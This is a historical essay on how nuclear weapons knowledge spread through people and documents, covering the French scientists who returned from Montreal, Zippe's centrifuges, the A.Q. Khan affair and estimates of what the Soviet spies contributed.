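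France founded its atomic energy commission, the CEA, in October 1945, and Joliot wanted the exiles back. John Cockcroft, the British physicist who by then ran the Montreal Laboratory, made their return easier. Kowarski told an interviewer more than twenty years later that Cockcroft had him spend his last weeks reading in the laboratory's library. He was not allowed to take written documents to France, but Cockcroft defined a document as several consecutive written sheets, so a few words in a pocket diary did not count. Guéron interpreted the rule even more loosely. Delime found an exercise book that Guéron had brought back from Montreal, with more than a hundred pages of data and diagrams on the chemistry of uranium and on how radiation damages metals.

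The official position changed within weeks. In December 1945 Cockcroft wrote to Guéron and Kowarski that he had every reason to believe they could use their knowledge in France. In early January he added that nobody expected them to observe their oath of secrecy strictly, as long as they kept the information within government circles. On 31 January he withdrew both letters, saying he had been misinformed. A few days later, when the two men had already sailed, Anderson reminded them of their undertaking to disclose nothing. The Historical Archives of the European Union describe the French as informally authorised to go home and use what they knew. This fairly describes Cockcroft's wishes but omits the formal refusal.

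Cockcroft even added to the knowledge Kowarski could take home. In late January 1946, when Kowarski had resigned and was passing through England, Cockcroft asked him to inspect a uranium metal factory near Liverpool and report on its progress. Kowarski took this as a tactful way of letting him learn the process. Delime agrees, because Cockcroft did not need the information and the visit produced no written report. This interpretation rests mainly on Kowarski's memory, but it fits Cockcroft's letters.

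At the CEA, Kowarski became director of scientific services, while Guéron and Goldschmidt each ran a branch of chemistry. Their first task was to build a reactor. In March 1946 Joliot asked for one that was fuelled with uranium metal, cooled and moderated with heavy water, and able to produce a few hundred kilowatts. This design closely resembled a reactor Kowarski had seen in Chicago in 1944. But French industry had never produced uranium metal in quantity, and the company Guéron had commissioned made little progress. In July 1947 the team switched to uranium oxide and gave up on useful power. The new design was close to ZEEP, the small reactor Kowarski had built in Canada, which had started up in September 1945. Goldschmidt thought the switch would save two years.

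The reactor, called ZOE, started up on 15 December 1948, less than sixteen months after construction began. Groves had predicted that the French would need fifteen years. Delime attributes the achievement almost entirely to the returned exiles. Guéron later recalled that he, Kowarski and Goldschmidt were the people who knew how to do things, under superiors who did not much want to learn. Crediting the exiles is convincing for the design, since ZOE clearly resembles ZEEP. But the team also needed uranium concentrate, some of which it found hidden in Morocco, and several tonnes of Norwegian heavy water. The failure with uranium metal also shows the limits of the exiles' experience, since Kowarski had seen a metal plant for only a few days and no one in the group had ever run one.

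ZOE was a research reactor, and France was still far from a bomb. Theatrum Belli's *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys (1939-1945)* dates the first French test to 13 February 1960, more than eleven years later. The exiles' most direct contribution to the bomb was probably Goldschmidt's experience with plutonium, which he had worked on in Chicago in 1942 before developing his own way of extracting it in Montreal. Not all the exiles wanted a weapon. Auger told the British in 1945 that he opposed a French bomb, and Guéron had a reputation inside the CEA for opposing it. The exiles nevertheless trained the first generation of French nuclear engineers, and had no control over what those engineers later built.

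### Gernot Zippe and the centrifuge

Knowledge also left the Soviet program. After the war the Soviet Union took scientists and whole laboratories from Germany and its neighbours, so its national program relied partly on foreigners who had little choice. Nuclear Engineering International recounts that Gernot Zippe was in a detention camp in the summer of 1946 when the German physicist Manfred von Ardenne had him moved to an institute at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. There he ran the experiments on centrifuge rotors for a group trying to separate uranium isotopes. The Manhattan Project had considered centrifuges developed by the University of Virginia physicist Jesse Beams, but chose gaseous diffusion instead.

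A long centrifuge separates isotopes better than a short one, but as its rotor speeds up, it passes through certain speeds at which it vibrates violently and may break. By Zippe's own account, his team found in 1952 that it could join short tubes with flexible bellows, which let the rotor pass through those speeds safely. Six three-metre machines ran for more than a thousand hours. He later hung the rotor from ring magnets, so its upper end needed no ordinary bearing, and used small tubes inside the rotor to draw off the separated gas.

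Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956 and went to work for the German company Degussa. At a conference in 1957 he realised how advanced the Soviet designs were, and he patented a short centrifuge based on them. From 1958 to 1960 he worked with Beams in Virginia under an arrangement that shared the results with Degussa and with the American and West German atomic authorities. Carrigan notes that Iraqi scientists later used the specifications in a report Zippe wrote in 1960. Within four years of leaving the Soviet Union, he had made much of his knowledge explicit, so that people who had never met him could use it. His basic designs underlie modern centrifuges, including those that Urenco's partners developed and Khan copied.

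Nuclear Engineering International cites estimates that German scientists, through their work on centrifuges and other projects, sped up the Soviet weapons effort by five to ten years. Ten years is hard to believe for the first bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in 1949, only four years after the war. The centrifuge can hardly have contributed to that test, since Zippe's team built its long machines three years later.

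### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, an aerodynamicist born in China, went to the United States as a student in 1935. At the California Institute of Technology he helped found what became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised the American military on rockets, and in 1945 travelled to Germany to question its rocket engineers. In 1950 the authorities withdrew his security clearance because they suspected he had been a communist in the 1930s, which he denied. He then tried to leave for China. Officials seized his papers, detained him briefly and ordered his deportation, but they kept him in the country until 1955 so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left after talks in which China released captured American airmen.

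China put him in charge of its new missile research academy the following year. He had trained in an American program rather than one that several countries shared, so his case is only partly comparable to the British and French ones. It is also hard to say how much time he saved China, because the Soviet Union gave it rockets and sent advisers until 1960, and China's first missile was a copy of a Soviet one. The delay may have made some details of his knowledge obsolete, but it did not reduce his ability to organise research and train engineers, which China needed most because it had very few rocket specialists.

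### Dubna and CERN

Some scientists have joined weapons programs after working at shared laboratories that do no weapons work. China and North Korea were founding members of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, which the Soviet Union and its allies set up at Dubna, near Moscow, in 1956. Wang Ganchang, a leading Chinese physicist there, worked on elementary particles. He went home in 1960 and soon joined the bomb program. Wang had earned his doctorate in Berlin in the 1930s and also worked in the United States, so Dubna was only part of his training. North Korean physicists gained experience at Dubna too, but there is little public evidence about what individual scientists did after they returned.

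Jafar Dhia Jafar, an Iraqi physicist trained in Britain, worked in the 1970s at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He later led Iraq's secret effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets. Particle physicists work with magnets and beams, and such experience would have helped him judge the method and manage the engineers. This general skill is different from knowing how to design a bomb, and CERN had no weapons knowledge to pass on.

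### Where nuclear workforces came from

These cases fit a wider pattern in Carrigan's study, which found that successful bomb programs trained their own nationals abroad and rarely recruited foreigners. She started from the 1990s fear that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would move to states trying to build a bomb. The United States paid for projects to keep them at home. By her account, these projects made slow progress, yet the exodus never happened, which led her to ask where successful programs had found their people.

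Carrigan's most detailed example is South Africa. In the 1950s the country had scientists who understood nuclear theory but had never run a nuclear program. Five heads of its laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and one of them, J. W. de Villiers, later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. Waldo Stumpf, who also led the board, told Carrigan that the board had sent him to Karlsruhe to work on West Germany's fast breeder reactor. Most of this training concerned peaceful technology, and South Africa applied it to weapons. Carrigan sees the same pattern in almost every successful nuclear state, including Britain, France, China, Pakistan and India, among others. She also includes Iraq and Iran, which had made progress toward a bomb but did not have one.

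She reached this conclusion by comparing case histories, with support from earlier books and at least one interview. This method can show that a route was common, but not how much the foreign training mattered, because she does not compare these states with similar ones that sent scientists abroad and never built a bomb. There were many such states, since the American Atoms for Peace program taught civilian nuclear work to scientists from dozens of countries. A study of this kind can also miss foreigners hired in secret, which would make the state that hired them look more self-reliant than it was.

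Her claim about foreigners has important exceptions among the earliest programs. European refugees held senior positions in the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union used Zippe and other captured specialists. Later cases fit her claim better. Nuclear Engineering International reports that at least two experts from a German company, MAN, gave Iraq centrifuge blueprints and advice, and that Libya failed to make a working centrifuge despite help from a European expert. Neither country built a bomb, but the 1991 Gulf War cut Iraq's program short, so its failure does not prove that the foreign help was useless.

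Carrigan's advice follows from the pattern she found, even if the causes of that pattern remain uncertain. Governments had watched for weapons experts leaving Russia but paid little attention to who was going there to learn. She writes that, as late as 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

### Duty, careers and exclusion

Kowarski is the clearest example of someone who went home out of duty. James Chadwick offered him a place in England, but he chose France because he thought the results of his wartime work should go to the French Republic. He was born in Russia, so he was being loyal to a country that had taken him in. He gave this reason long afterwards, when it was an attractive way to explain a decision that had not turned out well. In a later interview, the American Institute of Physics' *Lew Kowarski* (1971), he said that his prospects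 in the French establishment had never been good and that Joliot had blocked his attempts to get a university post. By 1950 he was considering a move to Australia, and the next year he nearly went to the United States.

Others had reasons of both duty and ambition to go home. Kowarski, Guéron and Goldschmidt wrote in March 1945 that they would like to move directly from the British project to a French or joint one. They wanted to go home, but they also found their work in Canada intensely interesting and knew it would be useful to a future French program. A new national program had senior posts to fill, and people with rare experience could expect to get them. Halban, who had led the group and lost his position, took a job at Oxford in 1946 and did not return to France until 1954.

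A host country's exclusion of foreign scientists is easier to document than the scientists' private loyalties, because officials recorded what they did. The McMahon Act pushed British scientists out of Los Alamos, and losing his clearance led Qian to try to leave. Goldschmidt's case is the most striking because he had agreed to stay. In December 1945 Cockcroft extended his contract by a year, put him in charge of chemistry at Montreal and Chalk River, and doubled his pay. Goldschmidt was flattered, though he worried that colleagues who went home first would take the best jobs at the CEA. On 1 January 1946, the day he took up the post, he learned that the US government wanted him out because Groves would not allow a French citizen to be in a position to learn American secrets.

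Goldschmidt left Canada on 20 January. He recalled that Groves told him afterwards he could have stayed if he had promised to remain in North America for five years and cut all ties with the French government and French research. Groves had kept him from learning more about plutonium at Chalk River, but had also sent him to France a year before his contract ended. Goldschmidt headed the CEA's chemistry division until 1959, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

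## A.Q. Khan and the Urenco centrifuge in official and court records

UCN, Urenco's Dutch partner, had suspected Khan of spying since autumn 1975, but his return home at first looked as lawful as Goldschmidt's. In January 1976 he resigned by letter from FDO, the Dutch engineering firm that did research for UCN, saying he wished to live in Pakistan. According to Albright's *Peddling Peril*, a history of nuclear smuggling that draws on a classified Dutch report, FDO sent him a testimonial wishing him luck in his career, "perhaps for the benefit of your country".

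That classified report is the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), the main official reconstruction of the case. A committee of Dutch officials wrote it in 1979, and parliament received an edited version the next year. The government released the original only in 2005. According to the minister's covering letter, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2005), officials had blacked out names to protect the people and companies concerned. The committee could question witnesses while their memories were fairly fresh, but its members worked for the government that had cleared Khan.

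### Hiring and access, 1972 to 1974

Khan was born in Bhopal, in British India, in 1936 and moved to Pakistan at 16. He left for Europe in 1961, studied in Berlin and Delft, married, and earned a doctorate in metallurgy at Leuven in Belgium. A. Langstraat, a fellow student from Delft who had become head of FDO's metallurgy department, hired him in May 1972.

Because Khan was Pakistani, his application should have gone to Urenco's Joint Committee. FDO avoided this by saying that he would do only metallurgical research and estimating that he would see nothing secret enough to need the committee's approval. His supporters added that he had lived in Europe for eleven years and wanted to settle there. Nobody later checked whether he had applied for citizenship. The Dutch working group thought it "highly unlikely" that the Ministry of Economic Affairs would have approved him if it had known what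 he would see.

The Dutch interior minister, Johan Remkes, said in a 2006 parliamentary debate that neither the BVD, the Dutch security service, nor its Belgian counterpart had found anything against Khan. Both services may have been right at the time, since a 1972 background check could not reveal how he would react to India's nuclear test in 1974.

According to Albright, the ministry cleared Khan only for low-level Dutch information. The British file summarised in *The Khan Affair* lists his clearance as "restricted" in one place and "secret" in another. Either way, he had no permission to see British or German designs. Yet he visited UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting work, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). He was not cleared for the site, but his employers agreed to the visit and to many later ones. His colleagues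 liked him and came to regard him as the materials expert for the whole Dutch project, and they stopped asking what he was allowed to read.

In late 1974 UCN needed German centrifuge documents translated into Dutch, and Khan knew both languages. He worked on them unsupervised for 16 days in a temporary building beside the plant. Staff called the building the "brain box". Someone saw him in the area with a writing pad. His wife, who had no clearance, helped him translate secret papers at home.

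### From the letter to Bhutto to the flight home

India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. In September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Bhutto noted in the margin that "he seems to be talking sense" and had officials check Khan's job. Khan met Bhutto in Karachi during the Christmas holidays. Early in 1975 Munir Ahmad Khan, who headed the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC), recommended a secret centrifuge program.

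It is uncertain whether Khan had started collecting earlier. The British file contains no reason to think so, and the Dutch working group thought it unlikely that Pakistan had planted him. But Urenco officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited him soon after he joined FDO. A UCN employee told Dutch investigators that when he visited suppliers in Germany and Switzerland in 1974, he found that Khan had already been asking them questions. This is weak evidence of earlier spying, because the visits may have followed the Indian test and visiting suppliers was part of Khan's job. Laufer reports that Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he was hired, which is hard to reconcile with the access he later received.

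During 1975 Khan reportedly sent technical information and suppliers' names steadily to S.A. Butt, a Pakistani science official in Brussels who was buying parts for the project. Butt's efforts to buy parts exposed them both. In August he telephoned Emerson, claiming to work for a Belgian nuclear firm, and asked about frequency converters (inverters), which power centrifuges and keep them spinning at an exact speed. Emerson knew that a Dutch company had developed this type specifically for Urenco, and its enquiries reached UCN. That autumn a French manufacturer received an order from the Pakistani embassy that followed a particular UCN report. UCN officials then overheard Khan asking suspicious questions at a nuclear trade fair in Basel.

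In October 1975 FDO moved Khan to work unrelated to enrichment. Ruud Lubbers, the minister of economic affairs, decided against an immediate arrest and had the BVD follow Khan, but its officers found no clear evidence of espionage. Towards the end of the year, Khan still asked one of UCN's suppliers whether it could make certain steel tubes for a "connection". The company's drawing, dated 21 November, was based on secret UCN information about the bellows that Zippe had brought from the Soviet Union. On 15 December Khan flew to Pakistan with his family, supposedly on holiday, and did not return to his job.

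### Frits Veerman's warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, worked closely with Khan. In mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Khan also offered him a free trip to Pakistan more than once. The fullest review of Veerman's story is *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo in which lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) examined whether the government had wronged him.

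The memo accepts that in 1975 Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. It could not establish whether he named Khan. In 1976 he raised the matter with his supervisor, but only in general terms, because he knew the supervisor got on well with Khan. On 9 September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, Veerman detailed his suspicions to the parent company's management with a BVD officer present.

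Khan meanwhile kept writing to Veerman. In January 1976 he asked Veerman to empty his filing cabinet on a Saturday and hand the contents to his wife. Veerman refused. In 1977 Khan asked for photographs of secret equipment, and Veerman showed the letter to FDO's directors. He later told the BVD that one of them had wanted the letter burned because it would endanger the company if the police got it. In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job the following July. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded in 2020 that his dismissal was probably connected with his reports.

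Veerman's memory was not always reliable. He estimated that the BVD and police had questioned him about 30 times, but the BVD's successor has records of only three conversations between him and BVD officers. He also said he had told his superiors about Khan's odd curiosity while Khan was still at FDO, which conflicts with the 1979 inquiry's dating of his first warning to September 1976. The anonymous calls may explain the difference. Even if the inquiry's date is right, the security service had a named witness and specific allegations almost three years before the government began a full investigation. Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister in 2006, told the Tweede Kamer that the prosecutors had not been lax because Veerman had never been in contact with them, but this defense does not cover the security service, which had spoken with him.

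### The inquiry and the trial

The case became public in 1979, when a West German television report by Ernst Martin named Khan as head of a secret Pakistani enrichment project and traced his knowledge to FDO. The Dutch working group reported in October. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, the group said in the edited version of its report that it could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret information or given it to a foreign power, but that it was plausible Pakistan had benefited through him.

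Dutch prosecutors opened a case against Khan in 1981. On 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison. He appealed, and on 28 March 1985 the appeal court ruled the summons void, which annulled the verdict. The prosecution dropped the case that August. *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (2005), a report by the Dutch archives inspectorate (Rijksarchiefinspectie), confirms these dates.

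The inspectorate describes the charge as taking secret information. *More advanced Dutch Urenco nuclear technology leaked to Pakistan, Iran and Libya* (2005), a press release from the Dutch Campaign Against Arms Trade, states more narrowly that the trial concerned two letters in which Khan had asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge parts. If so, the court never had to decide what he had carried out of Almelo, and the verdict would be poor evidence of this even if it had stood.

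Donner argued that the appeal had not changed the substance of the verdict and that a second trial would have been pointless, since Pakistan would not extradite Khan and nobody knew where to send a new summons. Krista van Velzen, an opposition MP, objected that Khan had later visited the Netherlands several times, sometimes with official permission. Her objection weakens Donner's argument, because prosecutors could have tried to serve the summons during a visit.

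Historians can no longer check the evidence. In 2004 two of the original judges asked to see Khan's criminal file, and the archivist could not find it. He first said that someone had borrowed it about ten years earlier and never returned it, then that the archive must have destroyed it under its normal rules. The inspectorate found the archive's records too poor to establish what had happened to the file. It found only the verdict and the appeal judgment.

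### What Khan took

Albright lists detailed designs for three centrifuges: the Dutch CNOR and SNOR and the German G-2. Khan also learned about newer models and knew which companies made the parts. Laufer says Khan's list of suppliers had nearly 100 firms. A Dutch official said in Time's 1979 article *How another country is joining the nuclear club* that Khan had compiled such a list from the papers he was translating. Khan also had more than three years' experience with centrifuge materials. He told a colleague he carpooled with that he knew all the project's secrets and could build a centrifuge himself.

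Dutch ministers have disagreed about whether Khan stole centrifuge drawings. In 2004 the foreign minister, Ben Bot, wrote that centrifuges found in Iran and Libya strengthened the serious suspicion that he had. Two years later Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the minister of economic affairs, told the Tweede Kamer that Khan had probably taken none and had rebuilt the designs from what he knew. Brinkhorst pointed out that Khan kept asking former colleagues for details, so he could not have had all of them. But Khan would have asked the same questions if he had an incomplete set of drawings. Pakistan's first two centrifuge types, the P-1 and P-2, closely followed Dutch and German machines to which Khan had access, which is hard to explain by memory and supplier contacts alone. Brinkhorst was also defending his government against the charge that it had helped create a nuclear power.

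A separate dispute is whether the P-1 came from a German or a Dutch design. Many accounts, including Laufer's, trace it to the German G-1. In January 2005 the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel* reported that parts of the P-1 resembled the 4-M, a more advanced Dutch centrifuge that was still under development when Khan was at FDO. Both had a rotor made of four tube segments, for instance. A senior official who had worked on the Iranian and Libyan investigations told the newsletter that tracing the P-1 to the G-1 was a mistake and that the machine's "finger prints" were Dutch. Albright also describes a Dutch model as the basis of the P-1, which PAEC chose because it was much easier to build than the German ones. According to the Dutch Campaign Against Arms Trade, a secret Dutch report of July 1979 had already noted Khan's access to 4-M technology, but the version for parliament omitted this.

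The evidence that 4-M features reached Pakistan is therefore fairly good, but how they got there is less certain. Khan is the obvious candidate because he had access, but that does not prove he copied anything. The campaigners asked whether other people had leaked the technology. Khan did seek more help after he left. He tried to get the home address of an expert in mass-producing centrifuge parts through Veerman, who later learned that Khan had contacted the man anyway. Former colleagues may have filled gaps in what Khan already had, but neither Albright nor the campaigners name a second source for the 4-M.

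### How the partnership let it happen

Urenco's rules would probably have kept Khan out if FDO had followed them. The weakness was that the estimate of how much he would see came from FDO, a subcontractor that wanted to hire him. Once he was inside, only the Dutch controlled whether he could read the three countries' secrets, which were kept together at Almelo.

Officials also relied on security clearances for a purpose they were not designed to serve. According to the British file, anyone with a clearance was assumed to be safe with information useful for making bombs. But vetting was meant to identify people who might serve a hostile power, and Western officials in the mid-1970s may not have recognised Pakistan as a proliferation risk. The Netherlands forced a security officer to retire for failing to inform the Joint Committee, though the failure went beyond that officer's oversight.

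The Dutch told neither Britain nor West Germany when Khan left, although the partners' treaty obliged them to report a breach. In June 1979 the energy minister, Norman Lamont, told the Commons that the Joint Committee had discussed the case that month (Hansard, 1979). When Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, was asked in January 1980 why Britain had waited four years, she replied that a confidential Dutch report examined how far officials in The Hague had understood what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980).

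Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP, told the Commons why the Dutch silence mattered. Pakistan had bought inverters from Emerson's factory in Swindon, claiming to need them for a textile mill, and Britain tightened its export rules only after an MP asked about the sale in 1978. Dalyell thought British officials would have recognised the order sooner if the Dutch had warned them early. This seems likely, since an order for the same equipment had helped to expose Khan in 1975. The Dutch government was best placed to discover the leak, but it also had the strongest reason to hide it. Dalyell guessed that it had kept quiet out of embarrassment, and Albright likewise suspects that Lubbers feared the reaction of his partners and of an increasingly anti-nuclear public.

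British politicians disagreed about whether the partnership itself was at fault. One Conservative MP argued in Hansard (1979) that Urenco had never employed Khan and that the Dutch authorities were to blame. The Joint Committee took a similar view in September 1979, finding the shared rules adequate in principle. But it agreed to closer monitoring and to regular reports from each country's security authorities, which would let the partners see some of one another's checks.

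### Lubbers's claim about the CIA

Lubbers, prime minister from 1982, gave a different explanation in August 2005, when he told Dutch radio that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in 1975 to leave Khan free. According to an AFP report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, he summarised the request as "do not hold that man. Let him go, we will follow him". He added that the Dutch had left Khan alone again in the 1980s for the same reason, and that he had thought the final decision was Washington's.

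The claim is weak for 1975. A former CIA official who ran the agency's station in the Netherlands that year told Albright that he had not even known Khan's name and had lacked the staff to follow him. A CIA officer might deny such an operation in any case, but other evidence also weakens the claim. Albright found that senior American officials were stunned to learn of Pakistan's centrifuge project in 1978. Lubbers admitted that in 1975 he "did not think about proliferation at that very moment", and he had worried that Khan would pass secrets to commercial rivals. He could hardly have overlooked proliferation if the CIA had just asked him to help it track a nuclear smuggling network. Lubbers was also the minister who had decided against an arrest, so the story shifted blame away from him.

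Ministers rejected the claim in 2006, though less completely than it first appears. Donner said the transcript showed Lubbers only speculating, which does not fit the words AFP quoted. Remkes said the security service knew of no such request, but he would not say whether it had discussed Khan with the CIA. The claim is more plausible for the later period. Laufer records that American intelligence twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the *New York Times* published a similar account in December 2004. Dutch prosecutors still brought Khan to trial in 1983, and the difficulty of extraditing him is enough to explain why they did not try again. American pressure may have contributed, but no published document shows it.

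### From drawings to a plant at Kahuta

PAEC started its centrifuge project in 1975, before Khan came home, under the engineer Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood. Other teams worked on the uranium gas that centrifuges need and on the bomb itself. Khan joined in 1976 and soon quarrelled with PAEC's leaders. In July Bhutto gave him his own organisation, the Engineering Research Laboratory, with sole charge of enrichment. The laboratory had working P-1 prototypes in 1978 and first enriched uranium on 4 April that year, at Kahuta, near Islamabad. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had produced enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

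Khan's knowledge of suppliers was especially valuable because Pakistani industry could not make the specialised metals or precision parts. He later wrote that trying to make everything at home would have "cost an enormous amount of time" and probably ended the project, and he called his European contacts "an invaluable asset". The British file records an order for 6,200 steel tubes, and an American embassy cable from 1980, also headed *The Khan Affair*, gives the number as 6,500. These records document the purchases independently of Khan, who had good reason to stress his own contribution.

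Khan also needed a government behind him. *Time* estimated that the plant would cost at least $500 million, and PAEC, not Khan's laboratory, developed the country's first nuclear weapons. Bhutto had wanted a bomb before he heard of Khan, so when Khan made his offer in 1974, Pakistan already had scientists and buyers in Europe and was prepared to pay.

### Sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea

In the 1980s Khan reportedly began ordering about twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services, which were watching for imports, apparently missed his move into exports. His laboratory also had spare P-1 parts as it switched to the newer P-2 centrifuge. According to Laufer, Iran received more than 2,000 components and partly assembled units between 1989 and 1995. Pakistan's government maintains that the shipments stopped in 1991.

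Libya bought much more. From 1997 it received 20 complete P-1 centrifuges and parts for another 200, and in 2000 it ordered components for 10,000 P-2 machines. It also obtained plans for a nuclear weapon, reportedly of Chinese origin. A company in Malaysia made parts for Khan's associates, who shipped them through Dubai. The company said it believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 the authorities intercepted a ship carrying components for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya. Libya gave up its program that December and disclosed what it had bought, so the Libyan sales are much better documented than the others.

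The North Korean case is the least clear. Khan visited the country at least 13 times, and investigators suspect that he exchanged centrifuge technology for help with missiles. He has admitted selling enrichment technology to North Korea, but its government denies buying any, according to *The A.Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a Norwegian defence research report.

None of these customers needed someone who had worked at Almelo, because by the 1990s Khan's network could sell them machines, parts and introductions to manufacturers. Much of what Khan had once carried in person could now be bought. Buyers still had to learn how to handle the equipment, as Iran's shattered rotors show.

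On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television that he had initiated the transfers, which he called an "error of judgment". President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him and kept him under house arrest. Pakistan's government insisted he had acted alone but did not let foreign investigators question him. Military officers had travelled with him to North Korea, and missile technology would have benefited the state more than Khan. Breivik and Toft counted about fifteen people in eight countries facing charges by 2007, with sentences ranging from fines to seven years in prison. Pakistan had questioned about twenty people and prosecuted none.

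### Khan's motives

Khan was openly patriotic long before he had any secrets to pass on. During the 1965 war with India, he wrote to Dutch newspapers to defend Pakistan's role. In 1971 Pakistan lost another war with India, and its eastern half became Bangladesh. Albright writes that Western coverage of the Pakistani army's killings there embittered Khan. After India's nuclear test, he told Bhutto that Pakistan's survival was at stake and that "we must chalk out a line of action and start work on it immediately".

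Khan's letter to Bhutto is better evidence of his motives than his later interviews because he wrote it before he was famous or under suspicion. But he was also asking a nationalist prime minister for a role. Theodore Hall had also wanted to stop one side from having the bomb alone, but he was helping a foreign country, whereas Khan was helping his own and could expect a career there. Within two years of writing to Bhutto, Khan had gone from being a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor to running a national laboratory, which Pakistan's president named after him in 1981.

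Patriotism can explain what Khan gave Pakistan, and perhaps a barter deal with North Korea, but it hardly explains the sales to Libya. Laufer judges that Khan made those sales for money and reports that he received more than $100 million. Rivalry and vanity were probably also motives. The weapon plans sent to Libya reportedly carried a note that "Munir's bomb would be bigger", apparently mocking Munir Ahmad Khan of PAEC. There is little sign that A.Q. Khan wanted money in 1974, when his offer to Pakistan put a comfortable Dutch job at risk. His motives seem to have changed as his position did, so his later smuggling is a poor guide to why he made that offer.

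### The German engineers and Iraq

Urenco technology leaked a second time around 1990, through Germany, reportedly for money. Bruno Stemmler and Karl-Heinz Schaab were centrifuge specialists from MAN. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company's experts gave Iraq blueprints and advice. Unlike Khan, Stemmler and Schaab were not going home to build up their own country's program. A state that had no specialist like Khan could pay foreign ones instead.

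Khan may also have made Iraq an offer. In 1995 inspectors found an Iraqi memo, apparently from late 1990, about a proposal made in Khan's name. It offered to sell Iraq a bomb design and arrange supplies from Europe through a company in Dubai. The Iraqis seem to have turned the offer down because they suspected a trap. The inspectors could not establish whether the memo was authentic.

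## How much the leaks mattered: estimates, country comparisons and an experiment

The time saved is the gap between when a program succeeded and when it would have succeeded without the carrier. Historians can look up the first date, but they have to judge the second because it depends on events that never happened. Researchers have tried to improve on these judgements by comparing countries that had different amounts of help. An American weapons laboratory also ran an experiment in the 1960s.

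### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the American test in New Mexico. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is probably the fullest history of the Soviet program in English, thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. By that estimate, the intelligence would have saved two to three years. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that the spies advanced the program by at least 18 months, and other estimates run from six months to two years.

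Holloway based his view on the quality of Soviet science. The Soviet Union had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, and by 1941 its physicists had made much progress in establishing the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. Their ability made a Soviet bomb likely even without spies, and let them make good use of what the spies sent. Holloway thought the leaks would have mattered more if Soviet leaders had paid attention to them during the war. He did not work out how long each missing step would have taken, so his dates are an expert's guess.

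The improved bomb that the Soviet Union tested in September 1951 provides a partial check. Soviet physicists designed it themselves, so they could evidently do such work by then. But they had already built and exploded a copy of the American bomb, and nobody knows how they would have managed without that experience.

Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) treats it as an open question whether the stolen data saved any time. Soviet scientists could not take the data on trust, because the FBI might have planted it and the project's leaders had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. Checking, rechecking and adapting the data took a great deal of work. Gordin accepts that the data "surely saved much uncertainty". His argument is a good reason not to measure a leak by its number of pages. But checking a design that works is normally quicker than finding one, and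 Soviet physicists would have needed to do many of the same calculations for a bomb of their own. It is hard to believe that the data saved no time, though it could have saved much less than Holloway estimates.

The Soviet program also learned from the Smyth Report, a technical history of the American project that the US government published in August 1945, days after Hiroshima. Gordin describes how the Soviets used it as a guide to methods of separating isotopes, a checklist of problems to solve and a primer for thousands of newly drafted engineers. According to Dennis, the report covered uranium-235 extensively but contained little about the plutonium bomb. Fuchs and Hall filled that gap with the principle of implosion. Crediting them with all the benefit of following the American route therefore overstates their contribution, because some of that benefit came from the published report.

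The implosion design was especially important to the Soviet Union because it was short of good uranium. The Western allies had tried to corner the world's high-quality ore. The Soviet Union's poorer ore was adequate for making plutonium in reactors, but separating enough uranium-235 for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. A plutonium bomb needs implosion, so by passing on the design, the spies weakened the allies' policy of controlling materials.

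Even if the leaks saved the Soviets only a little time, they could have had large effects. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, and Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev think he did so partly because he now had a bomb to deter the Americans. If they are right, a two-year delay in the Soviet bomb might have postponed or prevented the Korean War. But by 1950 the communists had also won the civil war in China and American troops had left South Korea, so Stalin had other reasons to change his mind.

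### Britain and the Soviet Union compared

Fuchs worked for both Britain and the Soviet Union, so their bomb programs can be compared. Dennis points out that both countries tried to build a version of the bomb tested in New Mexico, Britain with Fuchs himself and the Soviet Union with his documents. If tacit knowledge mattered most, Britain should have had the advantage, but it tested its first bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Even counting only from its government's formal decision in January 1947, Britain took nearly six years, whereas the Soviet Union took four from the end of the war.

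The difference in resources may be enough to explain this result. Stalin gave the bomb priority over almost everything else and could order factories and prisoners to work on it, while Britain was still rationing food. The Soviet Union also had reports from Hall, Greenglass and other agents as well as from Fuchs. Britain had Penney and the rest of the returning Los Alamos team, but the McMahon Act had cut them off from their American colleagues and papers. With so many differences between only two countries, the comparison cannot show whether people or documents help more.

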